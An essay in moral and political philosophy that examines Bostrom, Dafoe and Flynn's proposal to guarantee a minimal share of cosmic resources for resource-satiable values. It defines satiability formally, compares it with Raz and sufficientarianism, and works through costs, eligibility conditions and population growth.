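# Should the long-run future guarantee a minimum for values that need few resources?

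## The proposal and the three reasons given for it

People disagree about what a good future would contain. A few of their hopes, such as bringing as many happy beings as possible into existence, would need vast resources however rich the world became. But a comfortable life for every human being, an end to factory farming, the survival of a language or a forest, and many other hopes would need only a small share of a richer world's resources. A value is resource-satiable if a very small share of all available resources would almost fully realise it. Writers on the long-run future, meaning the coming centuries and perhaps billions of years, have asked whether such values should have a floor, a guaranteed minimum share of resources whatever happens to the rest.

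The proposal comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who worked at the time in the Governance of AI Program of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They released a first version in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, revised it in 2018 and published it as a chapter in a volume on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The paper is about machine superintelligence, which they define as general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities. They expect that such machines could replace almost all human labour and raise economic growth by several orders of magnitude. They assume this will happen rather than argue for it, and ask what would follow for policy. The case for a floor depends only on the enormous wealth in their scenario, so it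 would apply equally to a world that became as rich in some other way.

The authors also decline to argue for any one moral or political theory. Instead, they use what they call a "vector field" approach. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's comparison of the versions, they added this phrase to the title and text in the 2018 revision. Let X be the emphasis that a person now gives to some objective, such as economic equality, and let Y be a set of unusual circumstances. The authors look for a function f such that, once Y holds, the person should give the objective the emphasis f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to everyone's starting point, so an egalitarian and a libertarian move in the same direction but still end up far apart. The method is useful only if f has a pattern. If every ideology responded to Y in its own way, f would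 be just a lookup table, and the analyst would again have to defend one theory or work through them all.

Bostrom and colleagues arrive at twelve "desiderata", features that deserve more weight in the superintelligence scenario than they would elsewhere, and they do not claim that the list is complete. The floor is one of the twelve. Anyone who accepts their argument should care more about a floor in a very rich world than in the present one, but may still care more about other things.

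### How great wealth changes the question

The argument for the floor, under the heading "Cornucopia", starts from the claim that many values have diminishing returns in resources, at least over reasonable ranges of spending, so the first dollars achieve much more than later ones. If the economy grows enough, spending a small fraction of it will bring many such values close to their maximum.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018 the bill comes to about $304 trillion a year. World product in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjustment for what money buys in each country, so the scheme would have cost between two and four times everything the world produced. Now let world product rise to about $6 quadrillion, roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. The same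 $304 trillion is then 5% of the total. (The authors imagine that the 5% would also buy futuristic health care and entertainment, but their arithmetic prices the income alone.)

Growth on that scale amounts to about six doublings. World product per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. The paper relies here on the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that doublings could come every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. Whatever the speed, a twentieth of output would fund a generous basic income after that growth, whereas today such a policy would pay far less, take a larger share of output and threaten to shrink the supply of labour.

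Their second illustration concerns foreign aid, and it carries the main idea. For a poor state it hardly matters whether it gives 0.1% of its product to the rest of the world or nothing, since neither sum changes much. An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1%. Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Take a poor state with a product of $10 billion a year, and a fantastically rich one with a product of $304 quadrillion, about 3,750 times that of the whole world in 2017. Divide what each gives equally among 7.6 billion people:

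| Share of product given | Poor state: each person receives | Rich state: each person receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nothing | nothing |
| 0.1% | about a tenth of a cent | $40,000 |
| 1% | about 1 cent | $400,000 |
| 10% | about 13 cents | $4 million |

In the poor state's column, no row makes a difference to anybody's life. In the rich state's column, the step from the first row to the second would end poverty, while the later steps would cost up to a hundred times as much and make comfortable people richer. This is why the authors think the gap between 0% and 0.1% could matter more than the gap between 0.1% and 10%.

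If a society is extremely wealthy, it may also hardly matter how much a decision-maker cares about something, so long as she cares at all. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a social planner who mostly wants people to have the meat they like but also cares a little about animal welfare. While the country is poor, she permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the country grows richer, the cost of restricting it becomes less of a burden, and at some point she legislates. A planner who cared more would have acted earlier, and one who did not care at all would never act, however rich the country became.

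The paper argues from these cases that, while it may be best in the present world to encourage as much altruism as possible, the priority in a cornucopian scenario would be to minimise the probability that altruism ends up at zero. The two aims can recommend opposite choices. Suppose one arrangement carries a 50% chance that the powerful will give away 10% of everything and a 50% chance that they will give nothing, while another guarantees that they will give 0.1%. The average gift under the gamble is 5%, so a planner who maximises expected altruism takes the gamble. But if 0.1% is enough to give everyone an excellent life, the gamble has a 50% chance of leaving people without such a life, and the guarantee removes that risk. The paper adds that generosity above the minimum would be welcome and that other items on its list support this further generosity.

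### The scale of the long-run case

An economy 75 times the size of today's is still small compared with what a civilisation might one day control. The outer limit is the affectable universe, which is everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that it is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light sent today would never reach anything beyond that distance. The sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so 10^22, or ten billion trillion, is a fair middle figure. An earlier cosmology paper, *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, which falls within this range.

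These are upper bounds. Spacecraft would travel more slowly than light, and Ord points out that at a tenth of its speed they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. He adds that 98% of all matter is dark matter or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may never be usable. Bostrom and colleagues count only the 10^18 to 10^20 stars that self-replicating probes could reach if no other civilisation is in the way, and suggest that these stars might support something like 10^35 human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe.

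The uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude but makes little difference to the argument. A billionth of the middle estimate is 20 galaxies, or about 1,300 stars for each person alive in 2018. A billionth of the lowest is still a billion stars, or about one for every eight people, and Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

Resources on this scale make the difference between two sorts of value extreme. A good life for everyone now alive is a resource-satiable value, because a tiny share of the stars would almost fully realise it and the rest could add very little. Creating as many happy lives as possible is a linear value, which means that its realisation grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Twice the stars would hold twice the lives, however many stars were already in use.

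### Epsilon-magnanimity

Bostrom and colleagues name their proposal epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter (ε) that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. A future shows epsilon-magnanimity if a wide range of resource-satiable values are realised in it as soon as this becomes possible "using a minute fraction of total resources". They have in mind values to which people have little objection apart from the resources they use. Their examples include basic welfare and a guaranteed income for every human being, community goods, ethical ideals, "aesthetic or sentimental projects" and expressions of kindness. A note adds help for animals, including wild ones. The values need only a little support. They describe the result as a weak form of practical value pluralism, in which society acts as though many different values counted and nobody has to agree that all of them do.

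The proposal does not require a poor world to make sacrifices, since it takes effect only if and when it would need just a tiny share of available resources. It does not settle how to use the other 99.9% or more.

The proposal is separate from universal benefit, another item on the authors' list, though the two are easy to confuse. The case for universal benefit is based on risk. The authors think that the arrival of superintelligence could endanger everyone, including people who had no part in the decision to build it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would bear her share of the danger. They argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which public policy should consider compensating people for the probability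 of harm that others' activities impose on them, particularly where nobody could compensate them afterwards because they would be dead or because those responsible could not pay.

A scheme such as a basic income for all might satisfy both requirements, but they have different foundations and can differ in size and in what they cover. The builders of the technology owe compensation to the people they put at risk, and the amount depends on the risk. If the danger to the girl doubled, the builders would owe her twice as much, but a floor would cost the same. A floor can also protect things that nobody owes compensation, such as an old cathedral or a dead language, which a very rich civilisation could look after for almost nothing.

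Bostrom and colleagues also argue for sharing as a form of insurance. Nobody yet knows who will gain most from advanced AI, and most people would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10% chance of control over ten lives, so they would benefit from agreeing in advance to spread wealth and power. This argument, too, is about what individual people receive, whereas epsilon-magnanimity is about which values are realised.

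### The three grounds

The paper says that a future which ensures epsilon-magnanimity seems intuitively preferable, but does not derive epsilon-magnanimity from a theory. It then lists "several possible ways to ground this intuition", giving three in a single paragraph, with one sentence for each.

The first reason is that many current stakeholders would prefer an epsilon-magnanimous future. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests or values are affected by how the future is arranged, though who counts is disputed. Those who would prefer it include, in particular, people whose interests are resource-satiable and lose out at present only because resources are short. For example, a few hundred speakers of a minority language might want their own school. Nobody objects, but the ministry always has a more urgent use for the money. In a rich enough future, the ministry could easily pay for the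 school.

The second reason is moral uncertainty, which the authors call normative uncertainty. Someone may be uncertain about a fact, such as whether fish feel pain. Moral uncertainty remains even when the facts are clear. The same person might become sure that fish feel pain and still doubt whether their pain matters as much as an equal amount of human pain. Philosophers describe such doubts with credences, the probabilities a person assigns to claims. She might have a credence of 70% in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 25% in one on which the welfare of all sentient creatures counts equally, and 5% in one on which unspoiled nature is valuable for its own sake.

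Somebody in this position has to act without knowing which theory is correct. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if the dominant actors of the future give some positive probability to various resource-satiable values, and if giving those values their due would take only a trivial share of resources, then a sensible method for dealing with moral uncertainty may favour doing so. They name one such method, the moral parliament, which Bostrom sketched in 2009. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain or vote on what to do. In a parliament of a hundred, the theory about unspoiled nature would have five seats. Its delegates could not win a vote on their own, but they might ask for a few protected planets, and the others would give up very little by agreeing.

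The third reason is charity. Some of those who control the resources of the future may want to be generous, or may recognise a moral obligation to be, and the authors say such people may have reason to make a special effort to bring about an epsilon-magnanimous future. They also offer a weaker motive, "to not be a complete jerk", for those who would not call themselves charitable.

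## What makes a value satiable in resources

All three reasons rely on the claim that a tiny share of a rich world's resources would almost fully realise many of the things people care about. Bostrom and colleagues support this claim mainly with examples, most of them easy. An exact definition makes it possible to test harder cases.

Let r be an amount of resources, and let v(r) be the highest degree to which that amount could realise some value if people used it as well as possible, with v(0) = 0. Let R be all the resources there are, and let v* = v(R), the best that anyone could do for the value with everything. The value is satiable at a share ε, within a tolerance δ, if

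v(εR) ≥ (1 − δ)v*

If ε is a billionth and δ is a thousandth, the value passes the test when a billionth of all resources could achieve at least 99.9% of what all resources could achieve.

One way to measure, as a percentage, how fully a value is realised is to ask about gambles, as Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill do in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025). Someone who cares only about that value must choose between a guaranteed billionth of all resources and a lottery that pays out either all of them or nothing. If she would enter the lottery only when the chance of winning is at least 99.9%, then the billionth is worth 99.9% as much to her as all resources. Someone with a linear value would give up the billionth for any chance of winning better than one in a billion.

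Whether a value is satiable in this sense depends on the available resources, R, as well as on the value itself. Good housing and medicine for everyone would have required more than a medieval economy could produce, but would take a negligible share of the output of a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies.

### Diminishing returns are not enough

Bostrom and colleagues start from the observation that many values have diminishing returns in resources. A value can have diminishing returns and still fail the test. Let k be a trillionth of R, and compare three values. One follows the curve r/(r + k), which levels off. Another follows the logarithm ln(1 + r/k), which rises more and more slowly but never levels off. The last is linear. The table gives the percentage of its maximum that each value reaches:

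| Share of all resources | r/(r + k) | ln(1 + r/k) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 50% | 2.5% | 0.0000000001% |
| A billionth | 99.9% | 25% | 0.0000001% |
| A millionth | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| A thousandth | almost 100% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a billionth of all resources, the value that levels off is almost fully realised, while the logarithmic value reaches only a quarter of its maximum. The logarithmic value gains another quarter each time its resources grow a thousandfold, and it would need about 97% of all resources to reach 99.9%. Its returns fall too slowly for a small share to nearly satisfy it. After the first billionth is spent, an extra unit achieves only about a thousandth of what the first unit did, but a billion times as many resources remain, so the small gains add up. For the value that levels off, an extra unit at the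 same point achieves about a millionth of what the first did, and all the remaining resources add only 0.1%.

This matters even for the guaranteed income of $40,000. Economists often assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling helps as much as the last. If that held at every level of wealth, people with a comfortable income would miss much of the well-being that more money could bring. Comfort might still be satiable, but the greatest well-being money could buy would not be. However, the evidence for this assumption comes from the incomes people actually have, so it is a poor guide to how someone would feel about owning a thousand stars.

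### Satiable principles and having enough

Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), though he applied it to moral principles. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that Raz calls a principle satiable if people can completely meet its demands, and insatiable if they could always satisfy it more fully. On his view, the principle that one should make people happy is satiable but the principle that one should maximise pleasure is not, and he criticises utilitarians for treating the two as the same. A principle is diminishing if its demands weaken as people come closer to meeting them, just as the case for feeding someone weakens as she becomes less hungry. Raz thought that all the fundamental principles of morality and politics are both satiable and diminishing, but he supported this "sweeping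 conclusion" by examining only one candidate.

Raz's test and the test for resources can give different answers. A value that follows r/(r + k) is insatiable by Raz's standard because more resources always improve it a little, yet a billionth of all resources is nearly as good as the whole. A principle that there should be a monument beside every star is satiable by his standard because it is fully met once the last monument is built, but that would require building at all 10^22 stars. For a floor, it matters whether a value can be almost completely realised with few resources, and the last fraction of a per cent makes little difference.

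Edward objects that Raz later contradicted himself. In a 2003 paper, Raz discussed a lifeguard who can reach either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. Raz said the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should go to the three because this comes closer to doing everything that reason requires. Edward argues that if morality can demand the impossible, Raz has no grounds for ruling out insatiable principles at its foundation. But a demand can have an upper limit that nobody can currently reach. The demand to save all five is met once they are safe, and a second lifeguard would have made that possible. Similarly, people cannot yet fully realise many of the values that a floor would serve, but they could with more resources.

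Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, points out a further ambiguity in the work of the philosopher Liam Shields. The word "satiable" can describe a value, such as autonomy (living by one's own judgement), or a principle about that value, such as the principle that everyone should have enough autonomy. Whether autonomy itself is satiable is hard to settle, because a person may be entirely free from coercion and still be able to gain more options or become a little better at weighing them. Huseby accepts that at some level the extra options become too trivial to affect how she lives, so autonomy is satiable for practical purposes. The principle is satiable in any case, because it is fully met once everyone has enough autonomy.

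A floor has to be judged by the value it is meant to satisfy, not by a principle that declares some amount sufficient. A government could announce that ten trillion stars filled with happy people, a billionth of the possible total, would be enough. Anyone who wants as much happiness as possible would still think the future had achieved only a billionth of what it could.

Philosophers group principles about having enough under the name sufficientarianism. Harry Frankfurt argues in *On Inequality* that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. According to Timmer (2021), every sufficientarian holds that it is valuable for people to have enough. Some add that no further rules of distribution apply above that level. Others, including Shields (2012) in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, add only that our reasons for helping people are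 different once they have enough.

Satiability describes how a value responds to resources, which is separate from what people owe one another. A miser might agree that a small sum would give his neighbour a comfortable life and still deny that he owes her anything. A sufficientarian might insist on a basic income for all while believing that well-being never stops rising with wealth. A satiable value also doesn't need a threshold at which people have enough. The curve r/(r + k) levels off smoothly, and no point on it marks a change in anyone's reasons.

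### Harder examples

A comfortable life for everyone now alive is clearly satiable, since a billionth of the stars would give each person more than a thousand. Later generations would have to be counted too, and their number might grow with the resources. Comfort is still satiable if comfortable people want other things, as they no doubt will. Huseby imagines someone already perfectly nourished who takes more vitamin D because it gives her a tan. The extra vitamin D does not nourish her any further. Similarly, someone with a good home may want a palace to impress visitors, but that wish belongs to a value other than comfort.

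Whether the desire for a very long life is satiable depends on how much a person wants each additional year. Suppose one star could keep everyone now alive comfortable for a billion years, which seems modest given that Earth receives only half a billionth of the Sun's light. If a billion years were enough for them, satisfying them all would use one part in 10^22 of the affectable universe. But if a person wanted every further year as much as the one before, her value would be linear in years, and therefore roughly linear in resources.

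Economists call being richer than one's rivals a positional good, because its worth depends on one's position relative to others. One person's wish for it is easy to satisfy. If she received a billionth of everything and the rest of humanity divided what was left equally, she would be about eight times as rich as anyone else. But if two people each want to be richer than the other, no arrangement satisfies both. Economic growth does not help, because multiplying both fortunes by a billion leaves their ratio unchanged. A guaranteed minimum could therefore satisfy either person's wish alone, but it could not satisfy everyone who has such a wish.

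Preserving one forest is about as satiable as a value can be, but whether preserving all wilderness is satiable depends on what "all" includes. Preserving every wild place on Earth would be a large sacrifice for the present economy but would take almost none of the resources of a civilisation that had spread to other galaxies. However, Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. Such a reserve would take no resources to build or maintain, but nobody else could use its stars, so they count as resources devoted to the value. If every untouched galaxy matters equally, the value is linear in resources, and a reserve of 20 galaxies achieves a billionth of it.

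The total amount of happiness is linear for the reason given earlier, that twice the resources can support twice the lives.

The absence of suffering anywhere fits the definition less neatly. A civilisation might be able to prevent all suffering with few resources, perhaps by designing minds that cannot feel agony. But nobody can achieve this by using a billionth of the resources well if the owners of the rest are free to be cruel. The definition assumes that how fully a value is realised depends only on the resources devoted to it. We can drop that assumption by writing v(r, s), where s describes how all other resources are used. A value is then securely satiable if v(εR, s) ≥ (1 − δ)v* for every s that might occur. Preserving one forest meets this condition if no such s includes someone burning it down. The absence of suffering fails, however large the share, because it needs a rule about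 how everyone uses their resources. Being richer than one's rivals also fails, because s includes how much the rivals have.

### Moral views about whole futures

Many people would say that their views about how good the future is as a whole are satiable too. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at a time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. It seems natural to think that such a future would be nearly as good as any. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, suggests instead that the gain from the present world to this utopia might be very small compared with the gain from there to the best feasible futures.

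Forethought's scale assigns human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things might go, a value of 1. A future that scores above 0.5 is "mostly great". A moral view is easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts only a few. The scale is based on gambles, so a view that scores the common-sense utopia below 0.5 implies that a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the utopia. Few people would accept this at first sight, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is not intuitively obvious to them either, but they conclude that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

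They begin with views on which value is unbounded and linear in resources. On these views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Using all the galaxies would not guarantee a future nearly that good either, because the best uses of matter and energy might be far better than ordinary good ones. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the value of experiences that no human has had, but the requirement of scale alone makes these views fussy.

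Linear views also have a consequence that many people find fanatical. They can favor a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with a 99.999% chance of extinction, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. If the utopia uses its star as well as the best future uses each of its 10^22 stars, the gamble has about 10^17 times the expected value. One way to avoid this is to suppose that value is bounded, meaning that no future, however large, could exceed some fixed amount of it. Bounded views seem to be the obvious way to capture the idea that some amount of resources is enough.

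Whether a bounded value is satiable in resources depends on what the bound applies to. The most natural answer is the value of the universe as a whole, but the universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations. Humanity's actions would then cover only a short stretch of the bounded curve, where it is almost straight. For example, suppose the curve r/(r + k) from the table applies to all the good in the universe, and a single alien civilisation has already produced as much good as humanity ever could. A billionth of humanity's resources then achieves about two billionths of the improvement that all of them could achieve, compared with 99.9% without the aliens. With many such civilisations the figure falls to one billionth, the same as for a linear value. Even humanity's best effort would barely change the total, but the choice between two plans depends on how their effects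 compare with each other.

To keep the view easygoing, one could apply the bound only to the difference that humanity makes, and set it low enough for humanity to come near it. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

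Suppose, for example, that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units if there are none elsewhere and 1 unit if there are already 10, for a total of 21 or 11. Plan B offers the universe a better prospect, since equal chances of 11 and 21 are better than equal chances of 10 and 20. Now value the difference d that humanity makes at d/(d + 10), which can never exceed 1. Plan A scores 0.5 for certain, while plan B scores 0.68 or 0.09, an average of about 0.38. On the difference-making view, plan A is therefore better, even though it offers the universe a worse prospect.

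### One part in 10^22

Even someone who accepts that result has to decide how to combine good things with bad ones. Counting them separately may seem most natural. Let g be the amount of good in the future and b the amount of bad, both measured in units equal to the value of a common-sense utopia around one star. The future's score is then g/(g + 1) for the good minus b/(b + 1) for the bad. A future containing only that utopia scores 0.5, which is the threshold for a mostly great future.

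Now suppose civilisation spreads to all 10^22 stars, and things go wonderfully at every star except one, which is as bad as each of the others is good. The good scores almost 1, but the bad star subtracts 0.5, so the future falls just short of mostly great. With ten bad stars the score is about 0.09, and with a thousand it is about 0.001, even though a thousand stars are only one in 10^19. If terrible lives are worse than wonderful lives are good, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, an even smaller amount of bad will lower the score by as much.

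Judging the future by its proportion of bad to good implies that creating happy people in a distant galaxy makes the misery around a given star matter less. The people living around that star could fairly ask why it should, even if theirs were the only such star in ten billion trillion and the future therefore counted as almost perfect by this measure.

A floor matters differently for the two parts of a view of this sort. The part about good things is satiable, and a tiny share of resources would take it most of the way to its limit. But the part about bad things, like the absence of suffering, depends on what happens to all the other resources.

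Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02. One serious failure, such as mistreating artificial minds that greatly outnumber humans, could then ruin an otherwise excellent future, even if nobody in power noticed anything wrong.

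The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the bounded curve to the result. A future with a thousand bad stars among 10^22 then scores practically 1. Forethought finds that this joint counting is the only kind of bounded view that is easygoing, and only when the bound is fairly low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Joint counting also has odd consequences. Suppose galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of horrors, so that the future as a whole is no better than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would make the whole future mostly great.

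Joint counting can also favour extinction if there is a limit to how good the future can be but little or no limit to how bad. In one of the essay's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A future with slightly more than a one in 10,000 chance of being the worst, and which would otherwise be the best, would then be worse than no future.

### What remains of common sense

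These arguments apply to theories that can compare any two prospects and that obey the usual axioms of expected utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a reasonable view might do neither. Common-sense morality very likely does neither. Most people have no opinion on how a galaxy of short, blissful lives compares with a galaxy of long, thoughtful ones, and may feel no need to form one. MacAskill also says that, all things considered, he is not arguing for abandoning common sense where abstract arguments lead to recommendations that seem wrong or harmful. People can therefore keep the intuition that a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible, but anyone who turns it into a theory of the value of whole futures has to accept at least one of the odd results above.

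A floor does not need such a theory, because it serves particular values and leaves the rest of the future open. Many values concern particular people and places. A woman who wants her grandchildren to live well, or her valley to keep its forest, has a value with a natural limit. A million forests on other planets would not make losing this one matter less to her, so her value does not become linear in resources when the universe turns out to be large. She also need not care whether the forest survives through human effort or luck, so the problem with difference-making does not arise either.

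But if she cared only about such things, it would not matter to her whether a trillion people in another galaxy were happy or in agony. Almost everyone who thought about those people would mind if they suffered, and some would also think it better for more happy people to exist. A billionth of the universe could give her grandchildren and her forest practically everything she wants for them, but to protect the strangers she would also need rules about the rest.

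## Which values qualify, what a floor costs and what would guarantee it

For Bostrom and colleagues, a value in the floor must need few resources, have a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with more strongly supported values only for resources. In their list of desiderata, they loosen the condition on opposition and ask only that people have little objection to the value apart from the resources it needs. How many values qualify depends heavily on which wording one adopts.

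### Testing the conditions

The planner in their example mostly wants people to have meat but cares slightly about animals. Animal welfare qualifies because it has a little support, from her, and hardly any consumers want animals to suffer. It conflicts with their desire for cheap meat only because humane farming costs more. Bostrom and colleagues add that bioengineered meat could eventually remove that conflict.

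Economic growth can change a planner's decision about whether to ban factory farming. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and she values a ban as much as a 1% rise in everyone's income. She will introduce the ban once it costs less than about 1% of national income. If it costs $10 billion a year, she will act when national income passes $1 trillion. A planner who valued the ban at only a millionth of income would wait until national income passed $10 quadrillion.

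This works because extra income matters less to consumers as they get richer. If the planner valued every extra dollar of consumption equally, a $10 billion ban would be as great a sacrifice in a rich country as in a poor one, and growth alone would never lead her to legislate. A tiny amount of concern is therefore enough only if the stronger value also has diminishing returns.

Suppose a few thousand people want to stage fights to the death between creatures that feel pain, and they ask for one remote planet to do it on. Their wish has some support, and it would use a negligible share of the resources of a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies. But nearly everyone else objects, and they would still object however far away the planet was and even if the fights used no resources. We can recognise this kind of direct opposition by asking whether people would object to a value even if it used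 no resources. Most meat-eaters' objection to animal welfare laws is not direct, because they would drop it if humane meat were free.

The fights also show that the resources a practice uses can be a poor guide to how much value it destroys. On the view described earlier that counts good and bad separately, a single terrible star system removes half the value of an otherwise wonderful universe. Cruelty wouldn't need a whole planet, either. Bostrom and colleagues discuss "mind crime", which includes the mistreatment of sentient minds inside a computer. Creating vast numbers of such minds might take very few resources, and they could suffer out of sight, with no face or voice to arouse sympathy.

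A wish that nobody anywhere live in a certain way fails to qualify for a different reason. A man might want no human being, on any planet, to live as a digital mind. Granting his wish would use no resources and might even save some, but it conflicts with how other people want to live. More wealth would not ease that conflict, because it isn't about resources. He might have a more modest wish that does qualify, such as to live in a town, or even on a planet, where everyone has a biological body. Many intolerant wishes have a local version like this, which a floor could satisfy with almost no resources.

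### Whose objections count

The man's wish cannot qualify for a floor, but it could prevent other values from qualifying. If a value qualifies only when nobody directly opposes it, his disapproval is enough to disqualify a community of digital minds on some distant moon. In a large population, almost any value will have at least one such opponent. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a value, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about 0.03%. Even a basic income for all would fail, because some people think unearned income corrupts those who receive it. The old cathedral would also fail if somebody regarded it as a monument to oppression.

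The looser wording stops one eccentric from vetoing everyone else's values, but it leaves unpopular minorities unprotected. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that under majority rule, most people might ban goods that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* imagines a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because people think them unnatural. Similarly, a religion that wanted only one valley to itself would lose protection if it were despised, even though being despised is why it would need protection.

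A better rule would depend on why people object as well as how many do. It would count objections made by or on behalf of anyone the practice would harm, and exclude objections to how willing adults live among themselves. The religion and the digital community would then qualify, and the fights would not, because the creatures have not agreed to take part.

Such a rule requires someone to decide which beings can be harmed, whether parents may raise children in the secluded valley, and when consent is genuine. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided human into almost any deal, and they conclude that consent would then need stronger safeguards than it has now. They wanted to avoid choosing between moral theories, but no rule about whose objections count can be neutral between all of them. The rule suggested here is at least modest, since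 people with very different moral outlooks already accept something like it.

Under that rule, most of the paper's examples qualify, including basic welfare, guaranteed incomes, community goods and expressions of kindness. So do forests and minority languages. Values that concern everyone's conduct, such as the absence of suffering anywhere, need a law instead of a share of resources. Bostrom and colleagues address part of this by making the prevention of mind crime a desideratum separate from the floor.

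### What a floor would cost

How many resources a floor requires depends on what it gives people. Giving one galaxy to each of 8 billion people would use 40% of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which is closer to an equal division than to a minimum. Forethought points out that equal division has dangers too, especially if people have little opportunity to trade. Many resources might go to people who have no use for them, squander them or use them to do harm.

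A star is an enormous allowance for one person, but giving one to each of 8 billion people would take less than a trillionth (8 × 10^-13) of the roughly 10^22 stars.

These shares would grow if humanity had neighbours. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the cosmos between different kinds of value, cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which alien civilisations expand quickly through space. In this model humanity would meet them after 200 million to 2 billion years and would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The essay raises the possibility that this would be too little to satisfy even modest values. With about 500 billion stars to a galaxy, the average implied by the figures above, the shares come out as follows:

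| Floor for each of 8 billion people | 20 billion galaxies | 30 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | less than a trillionth | about half a billionth | about one six-millionth |
| A million stars | less than a millionth | 0.05% | 16% |
| One galaxy | 40% | impossible | impossible |

A floor of one star each remains cheap in every column, so the worry about aliens applies only to far more generous schemes.

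However, a tiny share can be a vast amount. If the 10^35 human lives that Bostrom and colleagues think possible were spread over 10^20 stars, the upper end of their range, each star would support 10^15 lives. Giving 8 billion people a star each would use resources that could have supported 8 × 10^24 lives, or a million billion for every person given a star. To somebody who wants as many happy lives as possible, each of those lives matters as much as it would if no others existed. Like the planner who values every dollar equally, she has no reason to consider the sacrifice small just because the universe is large.

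If she values the future in proportion to the resources she controls, giving up 8 × 10^-13 of them is as bad as adding 8 × 10^-13 to the probability of losing everything. By her own standard, the floor is therefore worth accepting if it reduces the chance of a ruinous war over the future by as little as one in a trillion. Without some benefit of that kind, she has a reason to oppose the floor, but only because of the resources it uses. That objection doesn't disqualify any values, because the conditions exclude only values that people oppose on other grounds.

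### Counting claimants and values

All these figures assume 8 billion claimants. If the floor promised a star to everyone who would ever exist, the number of claimants could double only about 40 times before every star was taken. At a growth rate of 1% a year, that would take about 2,800 years. Copying a digital mind might take no longer than copying a file, and a population that copied itself once a day would reach the limit in about 40 days. Ships could not reach new stars fast enough to keep up, because the volume of space within their reach grows with the cube of travel time, while the population would grow exponentially.

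Bostrom and colleagues describe the same difficulty in today's system of child support. People may have as many children as they can, and the state provides for those whose parents do not. The system would quickly collapse if some parents could create as many children as they liked. A society would have to restrict the creation of new minds or accept that vast numbers of them might work as hard as possible for only what they needed to function. They prefer restriction. One version would require anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough to give it an adequate life without further help.

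They also suggest a rule for elections in which people might copy themselves to gain votes. The original would divide its voting rights with its copies, so that each "clan" kept the same total. A floor could be divided the same way. If a person owned a star like the Sun and her descendants doubled in number 40 times, each would have about 350 trillion watts, more than ten times the power all of humanity uses today. After another 40 doublings, each would have about 300 watts, roughly three times what a resting human body uses.

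This rule protects everyone outside the clan, but the copies did not choose how many of them there would be. A floor that guarantees enough for each person now alive is satiable, but extending it to everyone who will ever exist keeps it satiable only with a limit on the number of people.

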